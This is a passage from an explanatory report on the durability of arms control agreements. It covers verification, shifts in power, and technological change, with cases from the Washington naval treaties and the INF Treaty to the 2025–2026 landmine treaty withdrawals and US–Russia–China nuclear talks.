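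The INF comparison is the best evidence for the model, because the weapons and the countries stayed the same. But Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West for many reasons, so the new inspection design can't be the whole explanation for the treaty. All these cases also concern whether states reach an agreement, so they are evidence about how long agreements last only if the conditions that lead states to sign also keep them in, as the model assumes.

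### Technologies with civilian uses

Verification is harder when a weapon looks like a civilian product. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so calling something dual-use explains little. They separate two properties:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Low distinguishability means that states need more information to detect cheating.
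- **Integration** is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. High integration means that an inspector who checks one thing sees many others.

Distinguishability therefore affects how much detection a deal needs, and integration affects how much of it a state can safely allow. Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 weapons technologies on both properties, splitting some into periods because their properties changed, which gave 29 episodes. For each episode, they recorded whether states had reached any agreement to limit the technology.

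| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Agreements in 2 of 2 episodes (such as long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreements in 3 of 6 (such as nuclear technology) |
| **Wide use** | Agreements in 16 of 16 (such as warships and aircraft), 3 of them imposed on defeated states | Agreements in 1 of 5 (biological weapons after 1953) |

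Nuclear technology shows how narrow use can make up for the difficulty of telling civilian from military activity. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for a bomb, so only inspectors can tell which it is making. But nuclear plants are mostly separate from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces, so inspectors learn little about either. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear industry's secrets, but it didn't claim that they would expose its wider defences.

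Anti-satellite weapons fall in the bottom right of the table, which Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. The superpowers tried to ban these weapons three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could expose important military and civilian secrets.

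Vaynman and Volpe also explain SALT I differently. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched military missiles and space rockets from similar pads with the same boosters, so American analysts could see the sites but not tell what they were for. By 1971 the missiles were in hardened silos, and the space rockets were larger and easy to distinguish from them. Vaynman and Volpe think this change mattered independently of better satellites. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since analysts could learn from the silos only if they had pictures of them.

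The table shows a strong pattern, but Vaynman and Volpe did the scoring themselves and counted any signed agreement, however narrow. One of the four failures in the dead zone is motor vehicles, which states don't seem to have tried to limit. More importantly for durability, the scoring ignores how long an agreement lasted. The London naval treaties count as a success for warships although they collapsed within a few years, while the one agreement in the dead zone, on biological weapons, is still in force.

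### Verification and compliance

Data on compliance are scarcer than data on signatures. In *Governing Insecurity*, Reddie (2019) built a dataset of arms control agreements and tested how their type, membership, verification, and use of expiry dates affect compliance. Budlong cites this study for the finding that the risk of non-compliance is high at both extremes of verification.

Selection bias could explain the result for stringent verification. The trade-off could also contribute, because a state that finds inspections threatening may obstruct them, as Iraq did, and obstruction is itself a violation.

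Strict inspections also reveal more of the cheating. Suppose 30% of states cheat whatever the terms. If strict inspections catch nine cheats in ten, the recorded rate would be 27%, but if an agreement without inspections exposes only one in three, it would be 10%. Agreements without verification therefore probably have more violations than the record shows, which makes Reddie's finding about them more worrying and his finding about agreements with strict inspections harder to interpret.

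The verification scores that Miars and colleagues built from the Uppsala data measure the checks in an agreement, not compliance with it. The number of checking mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access have the most weight in the scores. Whether inspections happen automatically and how much of a weapon's life they cover have somewhat less, and the inspectors' independence and the use of national technical means have the least. Agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher on average than agreements on low-risk ones, but there are large exceptions. Two-party agreements tend to score higher than multi-party ones, even for equally dangerous weapons, which Miars and colleagues attribute to the superpowers' equal ability to demand checks from each other.

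A single verification score for each agreement can mislead when the checks change over time. The INF Treaty scores near the top, even though it had no inspections for its last eighteen years.

### The INF Treaty

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Each side also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified, and the parties then relied on national technical means. Vaynman and Volpe explain the time limit as a compromise, because the banned missiles shared bases and factories with other weapons and neither side wanted permanent visitors there.

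In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range banned by the INF Treaty. American officials later said the flight tests had begun in the late 2000s. Russia denied the charge, and in January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister as proof of compliance. The United States rejected the display as evidence because a canister can't show how far a missile flies, and it left the treaty that August.

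Continued inspections might not have saved the agreement, although they might have deterred the new missile and would have given the two sides a better way to argue about its range. The inspections had covered sites linked to the old missiles, so they might well have missed a new one developed elsewhere. American intelligence did detect the violation, but five years of accusations didn't change Russia's behaviour.

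In the model, detection deters cheating because the cheater loses something valuable when the deal ends. By the 2010s Russia seems to have thought it had little to lose, and some American officials also wanted to be free of the limits. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, argues that Moscow's violations since 1984 have closely tracked the wider security environment. Ford was an assistant secretary of state in the administration that left the INF Treaty, so he had an interest in blaming Russia, but his argument fits that case. Relations were good during the inspections and had soured by the time the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation.

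### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It gives no one the right to conduct inspections. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a leak from the plant and said so, but had no right to visit the site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, and the convention remained in force.

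Members later tried to add inspections. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't reliably catch cheating and would put defence and business secrets at risk. These are the two problems that Vaynman and Volpe expect in the dead zone. Small laboratories can make biological weapons with ordinary equipment, and biotechnology is so widespread in medicine and industry that inspections thorough enough to find those weapons would also expose much unrelated information.

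Coe and Vaynman's first condition correctly predicts the cheating here, but the convention's survival is harder to explain. In the model, a monitor that can't trust the other side responds with an arms build-up or a conflict. The United States did neither, because it had given up biological weapons on its own in 1969, after deciding they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. Its restraint was worthwhile whether or not the Soviet Union complied. The Soviet Union had no reason to leave a treaty that hid its programme and imposed no burden on it.

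Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the convention is an exception to the Alva Myrdal Centre's claim about agreements without enforcement. An agreement can last without verification if most members would keep to it anyway, and a secret violation may not threaten it at all. But the convention's survival meant little for at least seventeen years, while one of its two most powerful members was preparing for the kind of war it was meant to prevent. Judged only by how long it lasted, the convention would rank above the INF Treaty, which rid Europe of a whole class of missiles for about three decades.

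### After a violation

*Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) distinguishes monitoring, the gathering of information, from verification, a political judgement about compliance. Even with good monitoring, governments can still face a hard decision about what to do next.

The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021) examines four cases in which governments had to make that decision. Three went badly, those of Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, Iraq, and North Korea, which built nuclear weapons. The fourth case concerned a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in violation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. American satellites spotted it in 1983. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down,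 and the treaty lasted until the United States left it in 2002 for other reasons.

The radar was a huge building in a fixed place, so nobody could argue for long about whether it existed. The Soviet Union also wanted a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which the United States refused to conclude until the Soviets had dealt with the radar. Neither was true in the case of the Russian cruise missile. Detection can save an agreement if the evidence is hard to dispute and the violator wants something it can get only by complying.

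Verification can also show that a state is complying, but this doesn't guarantee that the other side will stay in the agreement. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits in the 2015 nuclear deal, and the United States left anyway in 2018. According to an article in War on the Rocks about AI agreements, verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

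In the worked example, the chance of detection needed rises steeply as that interest falls. With a 10% chance of successful arming per period, the monitor needed a 28% chance of detection when the deal saved the two states 4. If the monitor becomes less averse to an arms race, so that the deal saves only 2, it needs a detection chance of about 66% to keep the other side honest. If the saving falls below about 1.4, even certain detection isn't enough. Inspections can make up for a modest loss of interest in an agreement if they were stricter than necessary to begin with.

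## What happens when the balance of power shifts?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement lasts only while both sides prefer it to an arms race. How well each side would do in a race depends on its strength, which changes over time. One side can therefore come to prefer a race even if both have kept the agreement.

### Why a rising state can't promise restraint

Suppose two rivals compete every year for influence worth 100. In an arms race the stronger would win 60 and the weaker 40, but racing would leave each of them 5 worse off. They sign an agreement that divides the influence 60–40 without a race, so its terms match their relative strength when they sign.

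The weaker state then grows stronger. If it could now win 44 in a race, it would keep only 39 because racing uses up 5. That is less than the 40 it already has, so it stays in the agreement. Small shifts in power therefore need not end the agreement. If the two states become equally powerful, the rising state could get 45 by racing, so it will want better terms. The declining state could also get only 45, so both would do better to renegotiate a 50–50 split than to race.

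The agreement is at risk once the declining state sees the change coming. While it is still ahead, it can drop the limits and outbuild its rival or, in the extreme case, attack it. Suppose that doing so lowers each side's payoff by 10 once and keeps the balance at 60–40 permanently. Suppose also that the future counts three times as much as the present because it lasts longer. Breaking the agreement now is then worth 60 − 10 + 3 × 60, or 230, to the declining state. If it stays in the agreement, its future share can be at most 5 above its future strength, because beyond that point the rising state would rather race.

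| Declining state's future strength | Most it can get later | What it must get now to stay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 60 | 50 | The current 60 is enough |
| 50 | 55 | 65 | The rising state must give up a little now |
| 40 | 45 | 95 | The rising state must give up nearly everything now |
| 30 | 35 | 125 | No deal is possible |

A believable promise would solve the problem. If the rising state guaranteed the declining state 57 even after the declining state's strength fell to 40, both would do better than if the agreement broke down. But by then the rising state could get 55 from a race and only 43 from keeping its promise, and no court can enforce the promise. The rising state can't trust the declining state's promises either, because it knows the declining state has a reason to act while still ahead. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon used it in 1995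 to explain why states sometimes fight preventive wars when a bargain would have left both better off.

The example also shows why such shifts are hard to manage. The rising state should make concessions now to reassure its rival, but this is also when it feels entitled to better terms.

Renegotiation works best when power shifts slowly, when the parties can adjust the limits in small steps, and when they can trade concessions on other issues. It also works better if the agreement limits whatever is causing the shift. A cap on warships can slow a naval build-up, but it does nothing about a rival's faster economic growth or new ally.

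Lippert finds a similar pattern in the literature on conventional forces. Agreements are meant to preserve the existing balance and are hard to adapt when it changes, and a state that sees its relative strength falling may leave even if everyone is complying. He adds that dissatisfied states sometimes stay because they doubt that a new bargain would favor them.

### Evidence from military alliances

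The most careful statistical test of this idea concerns alliances rather than arms control. In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) studied 304 two-party alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. They reasoned that leaders sign an alliance only if they expect its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, so alliances should end early when the conditions that made them worthwhile change. For each year of an alliance, they compared conditions with those in the year it began.

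They used a competing-risks design, a form of survival analysis for things that can end in several ways. A medical study might separate deaths from heart disease and deaths from cancer, because the causes differ. Leeds and Savun likewise estimated the risk of each kind of ending separately and treated an alliance that ended in another way as having left the study. Of the 304 alliances:

- 105 ended in violation, because a member broke a major promise or left early
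- 75 ended in renegotiation, because the members replaced their main military obligations with different ones
- 47 ran to their scheduled end
- 33 ended because a member lost its independence
- 44 were still in force in 2001, or the members had replaced them on the same terms

The alliances that ended in violation lasted 8.8 years on average, longer than the 7.9 years for those that ran to their scheduled end. The fact that an alliance lasted a long time is therefore poor evidence that its members were reliable.

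Leeds and Savun measured a state's power by its share of the world's total military, industrial and population resources. They counted a shift if either member's share had risen or fallen by more than 10% since signing. The table gives the change in the hazard, with their coefficients for violation and renegotiation converted to percentages.

| Change since signing | Early ending of either kind | Violation | Renegotiation |
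|---|---|---|---|
| A member's power changed | +88% | +154% | +30% (not significant) |
| A member's political institutions changed | +53% | +76% | +15% (not significant) |
| A member faced much less outside threat | +62% | +37% (not significant) | +67% (weakly significant) |
| A member formed a new outside alliance | +226% | +119% | +520% |

An 88% increase has a large effect over time. If an alliance had a 5% chance of ending early each year, the increase would raise that to 9.4%, and its chance of surviving ten years would fall from 60% to 37%.

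After a shift in power, allies became much more likely to break their agreement but not clearly more likely to revise it. A commitment problem would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because the gap between the two estimates could be due to chance. Leeds and Savun's factors predicted renegotiation poorly in general, and Chen (2016) noted a decade later in *Holding Hands While Parting Ways* that few scholars had asked why allies amend their obligations.

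The 226% figure probably overstates the effect of new alliances, as Leeds and Savun acknowledge, because a state may look for a new partner when it already wants to drop the old one. The threat result loses statistical significance if the cut-off for a large fall in threat is anything other than 30%. The power result holds for every cut-off they tried between 5% and 30%.

Alliances between a major and a minor power were 59% less likely to be violated than alliances between equals. Alliances that also covered matters such as trade were 62% less likely to be violated, though Leeds and Savun can't rule out selection bias in that result.

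Alliances are an imperfect guide to agreements between rivals. Governments enter both voluntarily, and nobody can force them to comply. But allies pool their strength, so a weaker ally is less useful, whereas a weaker rival makes limits less necessary. Leeds and Savun also measured each ally's power relative to the whole world, so they counted a shift when two allies both grew by 15%, even though the balance between them stayed the same. They excluded pure non-aggression pacts, the alliances most like arms control, because they think different factors determine how long those last.

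The effect of power shifts probably runs in the same direction in arms control, but its size doesn't carry over. It may well be larger among rivals, because one side's gain in strength directly endangers the other.

### The Washington and London naval treaties

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty halted most battleship construction for ten years and limited the five navies' total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. It also capped aircraft carriers and limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns.

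Japan had wanted 70% of American strength and settled for 60%. In return, the powers agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. This made it much harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. All the main navies began building cruisers to the maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a cap. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set totals for these ships, but only for the United States, Britain and Japan, because France and Italy refused to accept them.

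| Class and year of the limit | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers, 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers, 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers, 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers, 1930 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
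| Submarines, 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

In 1934 Japan demanded the same total tonnage limit as the United States and Britain, and they refused. On 29 December Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, which ended it for every party on 31 December 1936, the same day the London limits expired. Japan walked out of the conference that was meant to negotiate replacements. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in 1936 that restricted the size of ships but not their total tonnage. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the old maximum.

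A shift in power explains part of this. Japan had built close to its limits while the United States stayed well below its own, so Japan's fleet was more than 60% the size of the American one. In March 1934 Congress authorised construction up to the full treaty limits, which would have pushed Japan back towards the agreed ratio. Japan's ambitions had also grown since it seized Manchuria in 1931. The American refusal of equal totals also fits the commitment problem. The United States had to divide its fleet between two oceans, so equal totals would have let Japan dominate the western Pacific and press further demands there. Japan had already won better terms in 1930 and asked for more four years later.

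But the balance of power alone doesn't explain why Japan left the naval treaties. Its industry was only about a tenth the size of America's, so the treaties restrained the United States far more than they restrained Japan. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation in Washington, had accepted the 60% ratio because he knew that Japan would lose a building race. He was right, and by 1941 Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength that year to about 30% by 1944. That forecast became one of their reasons for going to war when they did.

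Domestic politics explains why Japan gave up terms that suited it. The navy was split between officers who shared Katō's view and others who considered the ratio a humiliation. When Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overruled the navy's general staff to sign the London treaty, opponents accused him of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the next year. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister forced out many of the admirals who had supported the treaties.

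The weakest of the three explanations is that countries shifted to building ships the treaty didn't limit. This strained the Washington treaty throughout the 1920s, but the parties responded by extending the limits in the 1930 London treaty. Some gaps remained, and Japan built torpedo boats just small enough to escape the London limits, so heavily armed that one capsized in 1934. But Japan's complaint that year was about the ratio, which closing more gaps wouldn't have addressed.

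The balance of power therefore gave Japan a reason to ask for more and the Americans a reason to refuse, while Japan's domestic politics determined when it left. That internal struggle might not have ended the treaties if Japan's army hadn't also been expanding in China, so the two causes are hard to separate completely.

### The CFE Treaty

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, negotiated the CFE Treaty as two equal blocs. Each could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Soviet Union had many more weapons in the region than NATO did and accepted much deeper cuts. When 22 states signed the treaty in November 1990, the Warsaw Pact was already falling apart. Both the pact and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, before the treaty entered into force.

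The former Soviet republics divided up the Soviet weapons allowance, and then most of Moscow's former allies joined NATO. The original tank allowances show how far this shifted the balance of power.

| Date | Allowance of NATO's members | Allowance of Moscow's side |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, at signing | 20,000 | 20,000 (the Warsaw Pact) |
| 1992, after the Soviet collapse | 20,000 | 6,400 (Russia) |
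| 1999, after Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO | 23,522 | 6,400 |
| 2004, after Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria joined | 26,850 | 6,400 |

The treaty was built on parity, but it now allowed NATO more than four tanks for each Russian one. The danger to Russia was smaller than this ratio suggests, because NATO governments were cutting their armies and held far fewer tanks than they were allowed. But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which also joined NATO in 2004, weren't parties to the treaty, so it set no limit on the forces NATO could station there.

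The parties renegotiated twice, and the first attempt worked. Russia complained that the treaty restricted its forces too tightly on its northern edge and on its southern edge, where it was fighting in Chechnya, and in 1996 the parties agreed to loosen those limits. In 1999 they signed an adapted treaty that would have removed the mismatch in the table by replacing the bloc totals with ceilings for each country.

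Russia ratified the adapted treaty, but NATO governments wouldn't do so until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the same summit. Russia didn't complete the withdrawals, so the original terms stayed in force, and Russia suspended the treaty in 2007. Russia also objected to NATO's enlargement and to American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. It went to war with Georgia in 2008, annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. When Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, the treaty's NATO members suspended their participation.

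Lippert says the CFE Treaty unwound because the adapted version never entered into force. He also describes Russia's complaint that NATO's gains in military capability were losses for Russia. Both points fit the commitment problem, and each side had fears. NATO wouldn't promise to stop enlarging, and in 2008 it declared that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members. Russia was recovering economically, and its neighbours had no reason to believe it would leave them alone once it was stronger. Those fears were a large part of why they wanted to join NATO.

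The shift in power explains why the 1990 terms stopped fitting, but it didn't make collapse inevitable, since the negotiators found new terms. The revision failed because of a dispute over Russian troops in two small countries that hardly affected the balance of power in central Europe. Even a sensible revision can fail if one dispute can block ratification by dozens of states.

### The landmine withdrawals

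Fear of a state outside an agreement can also drive members out. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. Russia never joined, and Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists it among the states outside the treaty whose forces have used these mines extensively.

In 2025 five states that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that this was the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Article 20 of the convention requires a leaving state to explain its reasons and wait six months. Withdrawal took effect for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, for Finland on 10 January 2026 and for Poland on 20 February 2026, according to Transcend. The treaty had 162 members in December 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty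 at 29* (2026), compared with 166 before the withdrawals.

In its notice, Poland cited growing threats to its security (United Nations, 2025). *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of Finland's decision by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, gave most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. It also identified political changes in the United States and Finland and Finnish demographic and economic conditions as factors. Finland has a long border and a small population, and mines let a small army slow a large one.

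Governments have already begun to act on their new freedom to make and use anti-personnel mines. Poland's deputy defence minister told the Associated Press (2026) that the country would use them to defend its eastern border. Poland plans to make the mines for the first time since the Cold War and may export them to Ukraine (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish, 2026, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*). Finland was also moving to restart production in October 2026 (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*).

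The five left because they had come to see an invasion by a non-member as more likely, which raised the military value of mines. Nobody had cheated, and the five weren't reacting to a shift in power among the members. All five border Russia, which fits this explanation. At the members' meeting in December 2025, New Zealand, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, all far from Russia, wanted stronger criticism of the withdrawals. But Norway also borders Russia and stayed, so the threat doesn't fully explain which states left.

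Ukraine had the strongest reason to leave but couldn't, because Article 20 delays the exit of a state at war until the fighting ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and the other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. Ukraine remains a member but says the treaty doesn't currently bind it. The restraint has collapsed for the five members that left but still holds for most others. Global Rift, citing Landmine Monitor, reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

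Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Its withdrawal, the first by any member, took effect in March 2025. It gave the same reason, the threat from Russia.

### China and the American–Russian limits

The United States and Russia have faced a similar problem with China, which no American–Russian treaty has ever bound. Suppose two rivals cap their arsenals at 100 weapons each, and one of them wants at least three-quarters as many weapons as all its possible enemies combined. If a third state has 20 weapons, that rival needs 90 and can accept the cap. Once the third state has 40, the rival needs 105, which is more than the cap allows, even though its treaty partner has complied.

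China was a minor consideration when the superpowers negotiated their main treaties. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026) reports that China's stockpile doubled from about 300 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, while the American stockpile was about 3,700. The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

Under the INF Treaty, China was free to deploy large numbers of the missiles that the United States and Russia had given up. Just Security's *The End of Treaty Nostalgia*, an opinion article by a former supporter of New START, argues that this contributed to the INF Treaty's end. Russia's violation was the official reason and would have been enough on its own, so it is hard to say how much China mattered. During Donald Trump's first term, several Republicans said the United States should let New START expire unless China also accepted a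 limit.

A third party's growth, such as China's, ends an agreement only if a government believes it has to match that growth. In the example, a state satisfied with half its enemies' combined total would need only 80 weapons even if the third state had 60, so the cap would still work. American strategists disagree about how many weapons are enough. Messmer describes one group that wants more warheads to counter Russia and China together, and another that thinks the current number is enough to deter both.

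The obvious solution is to bring China in, but its government has refused for years. Chinese officials point to the difference in arsenal sizes and say that China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first makes its intentions clear enough. Messmer thinks the American habit of treating China as a nuclear equal makes matters worse by encouraging it to wait until it is one. China may never become one, because the United States aims to be able to hit its enemies' nuclear weapons and would probably respond to any large Chinese increase with its own. Russia's condition for any new comprehensive agreement is that Britain and France be part of it.

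Just Security suggests that China may negotiate only when other countries' deployments put it at a real disadvantage, as NATO's missiles did to the Soviet Union in the 1980s, so the United States might have to build up its arsenal first. Messmer warns that an American build-up could instead start a three-way spiral in which each country seeks superiority over the other two. The 1980s precedent is weaker than it looks because China has far fewer weapons to trade away than the Soviet Union, which had thousands.

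Delay can also be a bargaining tactic. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that a government that seems too eager for arms control invites its rival to demand political concessions, so each side has a reason to hold out. He also thinks that leaders currently see little harm in having no agreement, and that during the Cold War this view changed only after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

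Diplomacy has moved a little recently. In September 2026, after hosting Xi Jinping, Trump called for arms control talks between the United States, Russia and China (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). They set out no steps towards limits. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts, but Trump said that China still wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons.

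A nuclear treaty among the United States, Russia and China would have to set a ratio between their stockpiles, as the 1922 naval treaty did for warships. A freeze at 2025 levels would hold China to about a sixth of the American stockpile. Japan left the naval treaties over a ratio of three-fifths, even though that ratio was much higher.

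## What happens when the technology changes?

An agreement's terms describe a technology as it was when the parties signed, and the technology can change even if the balance of power doesn't. This weakens an agreement in three ways. The limited item can become more valuable, so the parties lose more by giving it up. A substitute that the text doesn't cover can appear, as when navies under the 1922 battleship limits built cruisers instead. Or the quantity that the agreement limits can stop measuring what the parties care about, so that everyone complies and the arms race continues.

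### A ban on a weapon that didn't work

At the first Hague Peace Conference in 1899, the great powers rejected proposals to freeze military budgets and restrict rifles, guns and explosives. But the delegates readily agreed to ban bombing from the air, because nobody could yet do it well. Free balloons could not be steered, and when Austria launched bomb-carrying balloons at Venice in 1849, most accounts say the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines.

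Russia proposed a permanent ban. The American military delegate, Captain William Crozier, asked for a five-year ban instead, because inventors might soon build a steerable balloon. The US government was paying the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 to build an aeroplane.

The 1899 ban on discharging projectiles from balloons lapsed in September 1905. By then the Wright brothers had flown, and France and Germany were developing airships. A second Hague conference renewed the ban in 1907, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia, which had all ratified the first version, didn't sign the new one. None of them is on the list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it, and both were behind France and Germany in airships. The historical note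 in *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, attributes the great powers' new caution to progress in flight.

The renewed ban was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so it is still formally in force. In November 1911, during Italy's war with Turkey in Libya, an Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane. That month the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the House of Commons that Italy had never signed the ban and Turkey had never ratified it (Hansard, 1911).

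The 1899 declaration against bombing from the air ran its full term, but it probably restrained nobody, since no party had a useful way to do it before 1905. Such a ban can last if the weapon never becomes useful. The Seabed Treaty has survived partly because the nuclear powers have found better places than the ocean floor for their weapons. But aircraft did become useful for bombing, and the states furthest ahead in developing them had the most to lose by renewing the declaration.

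### Multiple warheads under a launcher limit

The Interim Agreement, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in May 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, both silos on land and tubes on submarines. Launchers could be counted by satellite, and their number was a fair measure of striking power as long as most missiles carried a single warhead.

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which the United States had been testing since 1968, offered a way around this. They let one missile release several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the Interim Agreement did not limit them. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) gives the limits and the warhead estimates that Alexander Haig, deputy to National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger, sent to Ronald Reagan in June 1972.

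| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 656 | 740 |
| Total missiles | 1,710 | 2,347 |
| Warheads on them | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |

The side with fewer missiles had far more warheads. MIRVs also made attacking first more attractive, even if the number of launchers stayed the same. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker must fire all its missiles to destroy 500 silos. If each carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and still have 800 left.

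In 1969 the US arms control agency predicted that the largest Soviet missiles could carry eight warheads each by 1978. Its director, Gerard Smith, argued for a MIRV ban that year, warning that when negotiators leave some weapons unlimited, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". But President Richard Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep the American lead. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) recounts that the White House offered a ban with conditions the Soviet Union was sure to refuse, including on-site inspections and the dismantling of early-warning radars. The offer helped to deflect Democrats in Congress who wanted a ban.

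The lead didn't last. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and, as Kieninger reports, was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles, which were larger than the American ones and could carry more. An official US Department of Defense history describes how the Soviet Union modernised its forces within the SALT limits until a couple of hundred of its missiles could threaten the main American land-based force. Later evidence from Soviet records suggests that the missiles were less accurate than Washington feared, but the fear turned many Americans against the next treaty. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". He wrote in *A New Approach to Arms Control* (Time, 1983) that multiple warheads had made the SALT approach obsolete.

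The Interim Agreement would score well on durability and compliance, since both sides kept to its main limits and went on observing them after it expired in 1977, but it failed to slow the arms race. Negotiators took nearly two decades to agree on a limit on warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979, set separate limits for missiles with multiple warheads, but the United States never ratified it. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads, using agreed rules for how many to count on each type of missile.

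### The ABM Treaty

The other agreement of May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited missile defences. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through, so leaving both sides open to attack removed a reason for an arms race.

The treaty allowed each side two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A protocol signed in 1974 cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and soon closed the site because it wasn't worth the cost. The treaty also banned any defence of a country's whole territory, and the testing or deployment of systems based in space, at sea or in the air. It put no limits on defences against aircraft or shorter-range missiles.

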